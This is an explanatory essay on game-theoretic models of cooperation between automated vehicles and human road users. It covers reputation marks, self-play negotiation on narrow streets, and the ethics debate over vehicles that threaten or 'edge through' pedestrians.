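A record can also influence drivers if strangers can see it. Zimmermann, Schopf and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Carrot and stick* with 39 people in a driving simulator at the Technical University of Munich. On a motorway, participants in the left lane received requests to open a gap for a car stuck behind a slow truck. Agreeing delayed them by 1 second and saved the other driver 11 to 17 seconds. At other times, they were in the right lane and needed a gap themselves. The researchers put them under time pressure and offered €50 vouchers for arriving on time. The participants were deciding whether to give up their own priority, whereas the retaliation at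 the bridge was meant to stop people from taking someone else's.

| What the left-lane driver saw | Requests accepted |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 67% |
| The other driver's record | 61% |
| Both drivers' records | 86% |
| An offer of points | 87% |

The record was a green, yellow or red mark that moved a step towards green with each acceptance and a step towards red with each refusal. When participants saw only the other driver's mark, they became selective, letting in 86% of green drivers, 58% of yellow ones and 36% of red ones. Overall acceptance rose only when participants also had a mark of their own to protect.

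The payoffs explain why the second mark mattered. When both marks were visible, the simulated drivers always made room for a green participant, half the time for a yellow one and never for a red one. Refusing a request saved a green participant 1 second. But if he then needed a gap before he could restore his mark, the refusal halved his chance of saving 11 to 17 seconds, an expected loss of 5.5 to 8.5 seconds. Refusing therefore loses more time than it saves once the weight on that next request exceeds 0.12 to 0.18, a lower threshold than at the bridge.

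In the version with points, the driver who asked for a gap gave up between 4 and 12 points, most of which went to the driver who made room. Participants became more selective about asking, requesting a gap in 90% of cases when they were late but only 18% when they were on time. Requiring points for a request can thus give priority to drivers in a hurry, which a fixed right-of-way rule can't do.

The other drivers were computer simulations, and they were unusually dependable. They always rewarded a good mark, and in the points version they never refused a request. Participants also always drove with one visible mark before driving with two, so practice may explain some of the increase. Without marks or points, participants accepted 83% of requests when two-thirds of the simulated drivers made room for them, and 56% when only one-third did. People apparently respond to how others generally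 treat them, even when nobody keeps a record.

*Carrot and stick* used points for a single drive, but other researchers have designed lasting systems. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) proposes "karma" points that users gain by yielding and spend by going first. They can bid more when they are in a hurry. Because karma can't be bought or sold for money, it gives the wealthy no advantage. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) describes an online experiment in which inexperienced people benefited from using such points. Karma still depends on δ, because points are worth little to someone who doesn't expect to need them.

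### Records, errors and blocked roads

Retaliation against strangers conflicts with privacy, because it deters people only if someone stores a record of their behaviour for a long time or shares it widely. In *How's how robocars might drive in the most chaotic of cities* (2019), Templeton writes that automated cars should not conduct constant surveillance, but he wants them to remember the licence plate and even the face of a driver who cuts in. A plate identifies only the car, so a whole family could suffer for one member's driving. The marks in the Munich simulator are less intrusive, since they summarise a few recent decisions and need not include a name.

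The bridge car may also make mistakes, for example if its camera misjudges who was nearer or if a driver swerved to avoid a child. Suppose it identified 90% of bullies but also misidentified 10% of innocent drivers as bullies. Pushing in would then raise the chance of retaliation by 80 percentage points instead of 100, and the δ needed to deter it would rise from 0.20–0.25 to 0.25–0.31. The threat would still deter most people, but innocent drivers would lose about a cent per round on average, half of what a bully gains by pushing in.

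Errors do more damage when both sides retaliate, since each reprisal can look like a new offence. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* cites research in which forgiving occasional mistakes did better than strict tit for tat. Templeton likewise wants fleets to act only after repeated offences and to let people contest their records. Letting drivers report one another would be riskier. Wolitzky describes how eBay sellers retaliated against bad ratings by rating buyers badly, until eBay ended such ratings of buyers in 2008.

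The most serious objection to the bridge car is that its punishment could delay people other than the offender. Nobody was waiting behind either car in the experiment. On a real bridge with three vehicles queued behind the offender, the automated car would hold up four drivers to punish one, and one of the queued vehicles might be an ambulance. The automated car's own passengers would have to wait too. Cooper and colleagues leave open how such a punishment would fit with a real vehicle's built-in safety rules.

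In a 2019 essay, Templeton goes further than blocking. He proposes that an empty car with the right of way should very occasionally not brake fully for someone who cuts in, and should accept a minor collision. With the payoffs of the opening section's game of chicken, a crash risk of 1 in 100 is just enough to deter a driver. A reader objected in the comments that deliberately causing an avoidable crash is a crime, and Templeton accepts that some places would have to change their laws. He also suggests a safer alternative, in which the company would send video of the worst offenders to the police. Drivers would then have reason to fear legal penalties even if they never met the same car again.

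## Two cars on a narrow street: cooperativeness as a setting

At the one-lane bridge, the automated car could punish a driver for pushing in because a rule gave the nearer car the right of way. On many residential streets, cars parked along both kerbs leave room for only one car to pass, and no rule gives priority to either of two drivers approaching from opposite ends. In *Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios*, Killing, Villaflor and Dolan (2021) trained simulated cars to settle such meetings without a priority rule or a threat of punishment. Each car has a number that sets how much the other car's progress counts in its own payoff.

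### Three actions and no communication

The simulated street is straight, with six to eight parked cars on each side and gaps between them. About four times a second, each moving car chooses one of three actions:

- follow the shared middle lane at 8 metres per second, or about 29 km/h
- pull over to the right, between the parked cars
- stop in the middle lane.

Ordinary control software turns the choice into steering and throttle commands. The time between decisions varies at random, so neither car can know when the other last decided. The cars can't communicate or reverse. They also can't pull over to the far left, so the custom of driving on the right remains even though neither car has priority.

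Each car senses its surroundings with simulated radar and ultrasonic sensors. In an interview with the engineering magazine Tech Briefs, Killing explained that the driving program has no memory but receives several successive readings at once. It can therefore detect when the other car is slowing down, which suggests that it will wait.

### What the cooperativeness value changes

While the cars are less than 80 metres apart, a car with cooperativeness c earns this payoff at each step:

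payoff = ((1 − c) × own speed + c × other car's speed) / 10.

The value of c lies between 0 and 0.5, and each car has access only to its own. Suppose one car drives through at 8 metres per second while the other stands still.

| Cooperativeness | Payoff for going while the other waits | Payoff for waiting while the other goes |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| c = 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| c = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

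A car with c = 0 gains only from its own progress. At c = 0.5, the most cooperative setting, it gains equally whichever car goes first, as long as one of them moves. A higher c therefore reduces what a car loses by waiting, but the car never gains more from letting the other go first than from going first itself.

A car gains 8 points for getting through and loses 3 if time runs out. If it crashes, it loses as many points as its speed in metres per second, with a minimum of 3. A crash at full speed loses 8 points, as many as a car with c = 0 gains in ten steps of driving freely. A slow crash loses 3 points, the same as a standoff that lasts until time runs out.

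Killing and colleagues include a discount factor γ in their equations but do not report its value, which could matter a great deal. A run takes roughly 20 seconds, or about 80 decisions. If γ applies once per decision, the 8 points for getting through are worth 3.6 at the start with γ = 0.99 and 0.002 with γ = 0.9. The paper therefore shows how behaviour changes with c, but readers cannot tell how much weight the cars gave to later rewards.

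### Learning from copies

The cars learned by self-play, in which copies of one driving policy meet each other. Killing and colleagues drew a new cooperativeness value, c, at random for each car before every run. During training, a second program, called a critic, scored the possible actions. It had access to the other car's cooperativeness, steering and acceleration. The driving policy learned to favour the actions the critic scored highly, using only what its own car could sense. Training started on streets with more gaps and progressed to more crowded ones.

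Each car was given one of six values of c, which made 36 pairings, and each pairing was run on 1,000 street layouts. The table shows the success rate at the best value of c for the car under test, and how far success fell towards the least favourable pairings.

| Method | Success rate | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: pull over once the other car is within 90 m | 89.10% | – |
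| Fixed rule: work out which gaps both cars can reach, then go as far as possible | 96.40% | – |
| Deep Q-network, a standard learning method | 97.30% | 6.31 |
| Soft Q-learning, which keeps several options open | 97.11% | 5.74 |
| New method, without starting on easier streets | 98.36% | 6.45 |
| New method, among copies | 99.09% | 5.53 |
| New method, with partners from other training runs | 99.05% | 3.06 |

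These figures are averages over many stages of training. One of the best policies got through 99.5% of the time with c = 0.3, however cooperative the other car was. A failure rate of about 1% is still high for daily use, because a car with two such meetings a day would crash or get stuck about once every eight weeks.

The fixed rules failed mostly on nearly symmetrical streets, where both cars had the same options and so made the same choice. The learned policies could break this symmetry even when both cars had the same c. Killing and colleagues think these policies responded to small details of the other car's movement. The random decision times may also have helped by sometimes letting one car commit before the other.

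### Two pushy cars, or two polite ones

Pairings of two uncooperative cars or two highly cooperative cars remained difficult. The project page for *Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios* compares the uncooperative pairing to a game of chicken and describes the cooperative pair as indecisive and equally inefficient. Killing told Tech Briefs that if both cars focus purely on safety, both will pull over.

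More cooperativeness on both sides doesn't always help, as a one-step version of the game shows. This calculation is not in the paper but uses its payoffs. Suppose both cars have the same c and must choose at the same time whether to go or wait. If both go, they crash at full speed and lose 8 points each. If both wait, they earn nothing. In the mixed equilibrium, each goes with probability (1 − c)/11.

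| Both cars have | Both go and crash | One goes, one waits | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 0.8% | 16.5% | 82.6% |
| c = 0.5 | 0.2% | 8.7% | 91.1% |

Raising c from 0 to 0.5 cuts crashes by three quarters, but it also nearly halves the chance that exactly one car goes. Results are better in the actual simulation because the cars choose repeatedly and can react to each other. But two fully cooperative cars still both prefer that one of them goes, and their payoffs don't determine which one. If one car has c = 0.1 and the other c = 0.4, the first has much more to gain by going, so that difference can settle which goes first.

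### Regard for others as an angle

Cooperativeness resembles a measure from social psychology called Social Value Orientation, or SVO, which describes how someone weighs their own reward against another person's. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, express a driver's SVO as an angle φ:

value = cos φ × own payoff + sin φ × other driver's payoff.

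At 0°, only the driver's own payoff counts. At 45°, both drivers' payoffs count equally, and at 90°, only the other driver's counts. A driver at −45° is competitive and gains from the other's loss. Killing and colleagues' scale covers only the range from 0° to 45°, and c = 0.3 gives the same ratio of weights as an angle of about 23°.

An automated vehicle can estimate a driver's angle from their movements, much as Armstrong and colleagues estimate γ. The program computes the equilibrium path for several candidate angles and picks the angle whose path is closest to the observed path. It repeats this as the car moves and uses the latest estimate to predict what the driver will do next. It adds up payoffs over a limited time ahead without discounting them.

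Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. Their baseline treated other cars as moving obstacles that stay in their lanes. With the baseline's error set to 1, a game model with purely selfish drivers had an error of 0.947. Giving each driver the single angle that best fitted the merge lowered the error to 0.821, and updating the angle during the merge lowered it to 0.753.

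Part of the headline 25% improvement therefore comes from using a game. Compared with the selfish game, SVO reduced the error by about 20%. The error is a squared distance, as in the Aachen test, so this corresponds to a reduction of only about 11% in metres.

The angle may not measure a driver's character. In one merge, a driver in the main lane first appeared selfish and left no gap. Three seconds later he dropped back and appeared more considerate, and after the other car had merged he closed the gap and appeared selfish again. His personality presumably did not change twice in a few seconds, so the estimate is partly a description of what he had just done. Merging drivers also appeared more competitive than others, but they may have had less choice because their lane was ending.

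*SocialDriveGen* (2025) objects that a single angle doesn't distinguish selfish drivers from reckless ones. A selfish driver cares a lot about himself and little about others, while a reckless driver cares little about either. Both can have an angle near 0°, because the angle gives only the ratio of the two concerns, not their strength. It also argues that drivers can realistically care only about another person's safety and comfort, because they usually don't know where that person is going or how much of a hurry they are in.

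An angle also doesn't measure what a driver expects of the other driver. Geary and colleagues calculate that in their lane-change game, drivers with random angles between 0° and 90° would make incompatible choices in half of all pairings, namely those where both angles are on the same side of 45°.

They then tested the role of expectations with 11 people, who each changed lanes four times next to an automated car in a simulator. Before each drive, the researchers told them that the car would be more or less aggressive, or more or less passive, than they had been, but the car used the same program every time. Participants merged behind the car when they expected it to be pushier than themselves, and ahead of it when they expected the opposite. A model that includes only the driver's own regard for others would predict no change.

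### Considerate or far-sighted?

Yielding out of regard for others can also look like far-sightedness, because a driver may yield for either reason. Suppose driver A reaches a gap on a narrow street. Pulling in now would delay her by 3 seconds. If she presses on, she and driver B will meet nose to nose 4 seconds later, and each will lose 5 seconds.

A selfish but far-sighted driver with γ = 0.95 per second values her later loss at 4.1 seconds, more than the 3-second delay from pulling in, so she pulls in. A short-sighted driver with γ = 0.8 values the later loss at only 2 seconds and would press on if she were selfish. But with a cooperativeness of 0.4, she counts her own 3-second delay as only 1.8 seconds and the two later losses together as 2, so she also pulls in.

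The two drivers behave differently once the later loss falls on only one of the parties.

| Loss if A presses on | Far-sighted, selfish A | Short-sighted, considerate A |
|---|---|---|
| A and B lose 5 s each | Pulls in | Pulls in |
| Only A loses 5 s | Pulls in | Presses on |
| Only B loses 15 s | Presses on | Pulls in |

An observer on a real street could check whether drivers pull in more often when several cars are queuing behind the oncoming one. A queue means more people are held up if A doesn't pull in, but it doesn't necessarily change what A herself stands to lose, so even a far-sighted selfish driver has no reason to respond to the queue.

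Engineers can likewise use either quantity to adjust a car's driving style. For the same kind of narrow-lane meeting, *Reinforcement Learning based Negotiation-aware Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021) varies how far ahead the car's planner predicts and tests the method in simulation and on a real vehicle.

### Partners unlike itself

Killing and colleagues' policies did as well with partners from other training runs as with copies of themselves, and their results varied less with partners from other runs. The researchers suggest that two copies share weaknesses that a partner from another run can make up for. But all these partners had learned from the same rewards on the same kind of street. Killing told Tech Briefs that the cars had not yet interacted with human drivers.

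Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. They trained a policy by self-play for 100 billion steps, rewarding it only for reaching its goal and penalising it for collisions and for leaving the road. They then put one car driven by this policy in 1,000 busy scenes based on Waymo's traffic recordings and varied the program that drove the other cars.

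| Program driving the other cars | Collisions the tested car caused | Tested car reached its goal |
|---|---|---|
| The same self-play policy | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| Simple rules for following a lane and the car ahead | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| A model that imitates human drivers | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| Policy with an aggressive setting | 3.6% | 79.3% |
| Policy with a normal setting | 5.0% | 73.7% |
| Policy with a cautious setting | 5.1% | 69.6% |
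| A mixture of the three settings | 5.0% | 73.3% |
| Replayed recordings of real drivers | 21.2% | 63.7% |

With unfamiliar partners that could react, the car caused 7 to 10 times as many collisions as it did among cars like itself. The 21.2% figure for replayed traffic overstates the danger with real drivers, because recorded cars keep to their paths even when a real driver would brake. The car caused more collisions and reached its goal less often among cautious partners than among aggressive ones.

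As training continued, collisions among copies of the policy stayed near zero, while collisions with the rule-following cars remained about ten times as frequent and did not steadily decline. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the policy had adapted too closely to its training partners. They got better results in most kinds of traffic by driving with a rule-based planner and using the learned policy only when the planner found no acceptable move.

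*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that its self-play method keeps its advantages with independently trained partners and with replayed human traffic. This more encouraging result doesn't contradict Distelzweig and colleagues, because a method can still outperform others even if all of them do worse with unfamiliar partners.

One remedy is to vary the partners during training, as Killing and colleagues did with c. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) go further by rewarding half the cars for creating situations in which their neighbours' policy has high uncertainty about which action to take. The resulting policy outperformed ordinary self-play on two sets of traffic scenes it had not trained on, scoring 99.1% against 98.0% on one and 82.4% against 78.0% on the other.

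However, variety alone may not teach a car the human rules. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and gave each a random mixture of rewards. They then set up 63 meetings between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a give-way line. No cars collided, but the main-road car yielded in 59% of the meetings. Hiding the line from the cars changed which one went first in only one meeting.

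The training had included no penalty for ignoring the line, and the cars had learned to avoid each other without it. This works as long as both cars have the same policy. A human driver on the main road would expect to go first and might not slow down for a car pulling out of the side road. In another simulator, with unfamiliar traffic, the Tartu policy sometimes pulled out to pass a car and met an oncoming one. Both stopped in time, but neither then made way. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles cooperating.

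Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) also find in *CounterPlay* that well-trained self-play policies fail mostly by yielding endlessly or deadlocking. Their program returns to a moment before the failure and tries again with settings from cautious to aggressive. It keeps a successful attempt only if the change doesn't make another vehicle crash or leave the road, or do so sooner than before. It then trains the policy to drive that way under its usual setting. This took 1% of the original amount of training and raised scores in all eight kinds of traffic that Distelzweig and colleagues had used. In Killing and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, c stays fixed for the whole meeting, so a cooperative car can't become more assertive after a long wait.

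A car that can resolve deadlocks may still not follow the conventions people use. *SPACeR* (2025) therefore adds a reward for driving like a model trained on human behaviour, so that the policy learns human habits as well as habits that work with copies of itself.

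## Pedestrians playing chicken with a real automated vehicle

Two cars trained by self-play can get stuck because both keep yielding. Among pedestrians, a car can get stuck even if only it yields, because people learn that it will always stop. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. In the European project CityMobil2, an automated minibus that stopped for every obstacle ran in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. *Game Theory For Self-Driving Cars* (Camara and Fox, 2020) reports that pedestrians got used to the minibus within days and began stepping in front of it on purpose, mostly for fun. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) reports that other vehicles pushed in too, delaying passengers on their way to work.

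Pedestrians rarely play chicken with human drivers, partly because they don't fully trust them. Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* points out that a pedestrian knows an automated car won't be drunk or distracted. As long as the car has room to brake, she can cross in front of it with impunity.

### A cyclist who knows the car will stop

*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) models an encounter between a cyclist and a vehicle at a zebra crossing as a Bayesian game, in which players can face opponents of different types. The cyclist can yield, get off and walk across, or ride across, and the vehicle can go or stop. Under the model's traffic rules, the cyclist has priority only if he gets off. The vehicle may be automated or have a human driver, and the model assumes that the cyclist can tell which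 by looking.

Against a human driver, the cyclist gets 20 points for cycling across if the driver stops and −500 if the driver hits him. Yielding gets him 8 points if the driver goes and 6 if the driver stops. If the driver goes with probability q, cycling and yielding are equally good when

−500q + 20(1 − q) = 8q + 6(1 − q), so q = 14/522, or 2.7%.

In the mixed equilibrium, the driver therefore goes 2.7% of the time and the cyclist crosses 6.3% of the time, so they collide in about 1 encounter in 590.

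In Michieli and Badia's model, the automated car's penalty for a collision is so large that stopping is its dominant strategy. The cyclist can count on this, so he always cycles across, even though the rules give the car priority. Cycling gets him 20 points, compared with 15 for walking and 3 for yielding. Michieli and Badia simulated a million encounters and found fewer collisions as the share of automated cars rose, but this follows from their assumption that such cars never fail to stop.

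Michieli and Badia then changed the rules so that the car has priority and anyone who crosses in front of it is fined 15 points. In the only equilibrium of the new game, the cyclist yields and the car goes. The fine alone does not produce this result, because cycling in front of a stopping car would still get the cyclist 5 points, more than the 3 he originally got for yielding to it. They also raised his payoff for yielding to 15 or more and made it best for the car to go when he yields.

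In another of Michieli and Badia's games, a pedestrian decides whether to step into a road with no crossing, and the vehicle then decides whether to brake. She needs about 2.7 seconds to cross one lane. They assume that an automated car travels at about 30 km/h and brakes at once. She can then force it to brake by stepping out when it is between 13 and 22 metres away. If it is closer, it can't slow enough, and if it is farther away, it doesn't need to. If a human driver is travelling at 50 km/h and takes 1.5 seconds to react, she can force the car to brake only when it is between 35 and 37 metres away. Quick reactions thus make it easier for pedestrians to take advantage of a car.

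### Sequential Chicken, square by square

Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, propose a game in which the car does not always give way. In Sequential Chicken, a car and a pedestrian approach an unmarked crossing at right angles, and the rules resemble those of a board game:

- Each player moves along a row of squares towards the conflict point.
- On every turn, both choose at the same moment to go slow (one square) or fast (two squares).
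- Neither can stop, swerve or signal, so each knows only where the other is.
- If both are within one square of the conflict point at the same time, they crash and each loses U seconds.
- Otherwise, each loses only the time it spends getting across.

The model penalizes delay in proportion to its length, so arriving two seconds late is exactly twice as bad as arriving one second late. It does not discount future outcomes (γ = 1 in the notation used for the other models), so a crash five turns ahead counts as much as one on the next turn. Any short-sightedness in real pedestrians therefore has to show up in the fitted crash penalty.

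Let v(y, x) be the payoffs that the two players can expect when the car is y squares from the conflict point and the pedestrian x squares. The value of each state depends on the states that can follow it:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Car slow** | v(y − 1, x − 1) | v(y − 1, x − 2) |
| **Car fast** | v(y − 2, x − 1) | v(y − 2, x − 2) |

v(y, x) is what each player expects from this two-by-two game at its Nash equilibrium. Since both players always move forward, every sequence of moves ends in a crash or a safe passage, and a computer can work backwards from those endings.

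The last turns show how this works. The numbers here are a simplified illustration, with a crash cost of 3 seconds and turns of one second, so that one slow turn puts a player half a second behind. If both players are two squares away, every possible move leads to a crash. If both are three squares away, the losses in seconds are:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Car slow** | Car 3.5, pedestrian 3.5 | Car 0.5, pedestrian 0 |
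| **Car fast** | Car 0, pedestrian 0.5 | Car 3, pedestrian 3 |

Suppose the car goes slow with probability p. The pedestrian is indifferent between slow and fast when

3.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 3(1 − p), so p = 0.42.

For any crash penalty U, the result is p = (U − 0.5)/(2U), which is 49.75% when U is 100 and approaches one half as U grows. In the one-shot game of chicken, waiting was safe, so drivers with a high crash penalty nearly always waited. Here neither player can stop, and two slow players collide just as surely as two fast ones. They avoid a crash only if they choose different speeds, but they have no way to agree on who goes slow, so each picks slow or fast with nearly equal probability. Players who are still level at three squares crash 51% of the time and lose 1.75 seconds each on average.

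Yielding is less urgent at five squares, because the players may still settle who goes first later. If both go fast, they reach three squares and expect to lose 1.75 seconds. If both go slow, they reach four squares and expect to lose 2.09 seconds, including the half second just lost. If only one goes slow, that player loses 0.5 seconds and the conflict is over. These losses give each player a 37% chance of going slow. The same method gives 26% at seven squares and 17% at nine. The figures for even distances are less regular, because a player who yields from an even distance has to slow down twice.

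Fox and colleagues conclude that when position is the only signal of intent, the best strategy for both sides must include some chance of letting a crash happen. A car that would never let a crash happen gives the pedestrian no reason to slow down.

The model has no term for the right of way, and the symmetric version gives neither side an advantage. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022), a review of research on the model, reports that the car gets to go first more often when a crash is worse for the pedestrian than for the car. It adds that buying a heavy vehicle can be rational for an owner in a hurry, because others will give way to it. An ordinary mixed equilibrium gives the opposite result, as in the one-shot game. A game with unequal players can have several equilibria, and the stronger party's advantage probably comes from Fox and colleagues'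 own method of choosing among them.

### Five hundred and forty crossings

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, by Rakshit Soni and Charles Fox, describes the first trial of Sequential Chicken on a real automated vehicle. The one-passenger vehicle was limited to 0.2 metres per second (0.7 km/h) for safety. Every half second, its computer checked whether it and the pedestrian would reach the conflict point at about the same time. If so, it chose "fast" or "slow" (half speed) at random, using probabilities that the model calculated by counting a crash as equivalent to a 100-second delay.

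Each of 27 volunteers crossed in front of the vehicle 20 times. They had to put one foot in every half-metre floor tile, which slowed them to roughly 0.4 metres per second, about as far below normal walking speed as the vehicle's speed was below a typical delivery robot's. They were told that the vehicle would sometimes let them pass and sometimes try to pass first. Because the number of crossings was fixed, dawdling only made their own session longer.

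A passenger could stop the vehicle at once by releasing a handle. Participants knew that he would do this if they were in danger, and that they would then count as "dead" and fail the crossing. Nobody was hit, but he made three emergency stops. The participants in all three cases said afterwards that they had been testing him on purpose.

Of 5,773 recorded data points, 572 involved a real conflict, in which the pedestrian and the vehicle were due to reach the conflict point at the same time. The pedestrian slowed down immediately in 26% of these and eventually passed first in 57%. The 57% is weak evidence of who would usually win, because the experimenter adjusted the vehicle's starting distance after each crossing to produce as many close contests as possible. The vehicle started nearer if the pedestrian had won and farther away if she had lost, which pushes the result towards an even split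 however people behave.

How often people yielded at each distance is more informative. Soni and Fox compared these rates with the model's predictions for different crash costs, and a crash cost of 3 seconds fitted best. At that value, the model closely matches how yielding increased as people approached the conflict point. Almost nobody had yielded at 4 metres away, but nearly everyone had by the time they reached the point, even if the vehicle had not.

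The curve is weaker support for the equilibrium than it looks, because it had one adjustable parameter and Soni and Fox did not test a rival model on the same data. A pedestrian who simply gets more nervous as the vehicle approaches would also produce a rising curve. When Kalantari and colleagues compared models in the Leeds simulator, models of gradual, imperfect choice clearly outperformed the equilibrium.

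The fit also assumes that both sides play the same equilibrium, but the vehicle was programmed with a crash cost of 100. In the simplified version above, such a vehicle goes slow 49.75% of the time at three squares. A pedestrian who valued a crash at 3 seconds would lose 1.5 seconds on average by going fast and 2.0 by going slow. Going fast is also better for her at every other distance. She would never have yielded if she had known the vehicle's program. Soni and Fox acknowledge the mismatch and note that real road users are also unsure of each other's costs. The 3 seconds is best read as the crash cost that explains people's behaviour if they assumed the vehicle was much like themselves.

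The model no longer fits below 1 metre. It predicts that about half of pedestrians will yield at each step, but nearly all did. Soni and Fox suggest that people may not have been playing optimally, or that dividing the space into squares may have distorted the result. A likely cause is that the model has no option to stop. A person half a metre from a slow vehicle can stand still and be safe, but a player in the model has to take another step towards the crash. Soni and Fox consider the misfit unimportant in practice because few people got that close without yielding first.

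### Why only three seconds?

People would surely give up more than 3 seconds to avoid being run over, and Soni and Fox would expect a figure in the millions of seconds for a real collision. The 3-second figure may be so low because participants were never afraid of being hit. The vehicle moved below walking pace, and someone was ready to stop it.

Another possible explanation is that the pedestrians wanted to avoid having the vehicle close to them. The anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into zones, and the innermost, the intimate zone, extends to 0.45 metres. The model counts a crash when both parties are in the last two squares. A pedestrian's squares in the trial were 0.2 metres long, so two of them cover about the same distance as the intimate zone. The model therefore applies the full crash penalty even when the vehicle comes that close without touching anyone,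 and the 3 seconds may be an average of many uncomfortable moments and a few feared collisions.

Discounting could have a similar effect. A pedestrian with a crash cost of 100 and a discount factor γ of 0.5 per second would count a crash 5 seconds away as a loss of only about 3, and at 0.4 metres per second, 5 seconds away is 2 metres from the conflict point. The published model has no γ, so it can't be used to detect this effect, but the data are available. A version with discounting would predict a sharper rise in yielding at close range.

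Earlier studies by the same research group help to narrow down the explanation.

| Study | What a crash was | Implied cost of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Board game | Two pieces meeting on the board | Close to zero |
| Two people walking | Bumping into each other | About 3 s |
| Virtual reality | A virtual car hitting the participant | Disputed |
| Real vehicle | Contact or near contact at 0.7 km/h | 3 s |

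In the board game, eight pairs of players started ten squares from the crossing and showed their speed cards at the same time. Camara and colleagues first told them to cross quickly without colliding, as if commuting to work. The model fitted their behaviour best when the crash penalty was about zero. In later rounds, the winner got two chocolates, the other player got one, and neither got any after a crash. Collisions became more common, which isn't surprising, since a crash now meant only two fewer chocolates than winning, and coming second meant one fewer. The researchers suspect that players were thinking about winning the game rather than how they would act on a road.

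The walking study used laser sensors to track pairs of people as they negotiated a crossing. Only 11% of their actions departed from the model's optimal play. Their behavior implied that they would accept about 3 seconds of delay to avoid a collision, which matches the vehicle trial. The walking study had no vehicle and no operator with a handle, so trust in the operator can't be the whole explanation. Bumping into someone at walking pace is harmless but unpleasant, so the match is consistent with both low danger and discomfort.

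People were more careful in virtual reality than in the 2026 trial, even though a virtual car cannot hurt anyone. Camara and Fox report that participants often yielded to the virtual car. Participants behaved much the same on a wide road with a normal car as in a park with a small one, so the trial vehicle's modest appearance probably does not explain the low figure, but its extreme slowness might.

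It is unclear how much participants in virtual reality valued avoiding a crash. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* puts this value near infinity. But Camara, Dickinson and Merat (2019), in *Towards game theoretic AV controllers*, found that participants valued avoiding a collision about 8 times as much as saving 0.02 seconds. Taken literally, this makes avoiding a collision worth 0.16 seconds, far less than in the vehicle trial. The two figures can't both describe the same quantity, so the claim that virtual reality brings out realistic fear rests mainly on how often people gave way.

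### Should a car keep a small threat?

A threat deters a pedestrian if the penalty, multiplied by its probability, outweighs what she gains by not yielding. Suppose she gains 1 second. If she considers a collision as bad as losing a million seconds, a one-in-a-million chance of being hit is enough. If the only penalty is discomfort, which she considers as bad as losing 3 seconds, the car has to impose it at least one time in three.

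If people kept stepping out despite the one-in-a-million threat, a fleet with a million such encounters a day would deliberately hit someone about once a day. Such a small threat may also fail to deter pedestrians, because they cannot tell from experience whether the chance is one in a million or zero and would have to read about it, perhaps after an accident.

*Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* calls programmed collisions unethical and warns that a court might treat a resulting death as premeditated. It therefore favours frequent small penalties, such as coming uncomfortably close to a pedestrian. Even these have almost no precedent in engineering, where engineers have a duty to make systems safe for the public. The closest comparison it offers is the 2014 controversy over a Facebook experiment that made some users sad without their consent.

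In a 2018 public consultation, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked whether an automated vehicle might ever "edge through" pedestrians, so that someone who did not move could be injured. According to the Scottish Law Commission's published analysis, 125 people and organisations responded to this question. About 60 were strongly opposed, and about 30 made arguments in favour, mostly with conditions.

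Fox argued in his response that a vehicle must be able to carry out a credible threat "in order to make any progress at all". The driving-software company Wayve thought edging through would probably be necessary in most city centres. FiveAI, another developer, saw nothing wrong with pedestrians expecting some risk if they refused to move, as they do with human drivers.

Fox's "must" is too strong as a general claim. It holds in a model where a car can influence people only by its position and the danger it poses. But a fine can also deter people from pushing in, as in Michieli and Badia's altered game, and so can retaliation in a later encounter. A rule giving the car priority won't be enough if the car always stops and nothing happens to those who push in.

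Many opponents objected that edging through implies vehicles matter more than pedestrians. John Parkin, a professor who responded, wrote that cities are for people and that automated vehicles should be subservient to their needs. On this view, a car that waits for a stream of pedestrians is working properly. Waiting still delays the passengers, who on the minibus in La Rochelle and Trikala were using public transport.

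The risk would also be greater for some people than others, because a threat can influence only those who notice it and can get out of the way. A blind pedestrian can't see the car edging forward, and a wheelchair user may be unable to move in time. The commissions gave the example of a group gathered around an injured person lying in the road, which a human driver would recognize at once and a computer might not.

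Legal priority makes the threat even harder to defend. In Great Britain, a pedestrian on a zebra crossing has the right of way, so a car that used Sequential Chicken there would sometimes try to take priority from her. An engineer could switch the game off at marked crossings, but pedestrians crossing a side road have a claim to priority under Rule H2 even where the road has no markings. The argument for a threat is strongest where the car has priority and people block it for fun.

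Respondents to the consultation proposed milder methods, such as having the car sound a warning, choose a route away from crowds or hand control to a person on board. Some suggested spraying water, and others wanted to make obstructing an automated vehicle an offence, with the car's recordings as evidence. The walking and cycling charity Sustrans opposed any law that would stop people crossing the road where they like. A group of rights-of-way managers said that most rural roads have no pavement, so people have to walk on the carriageway.

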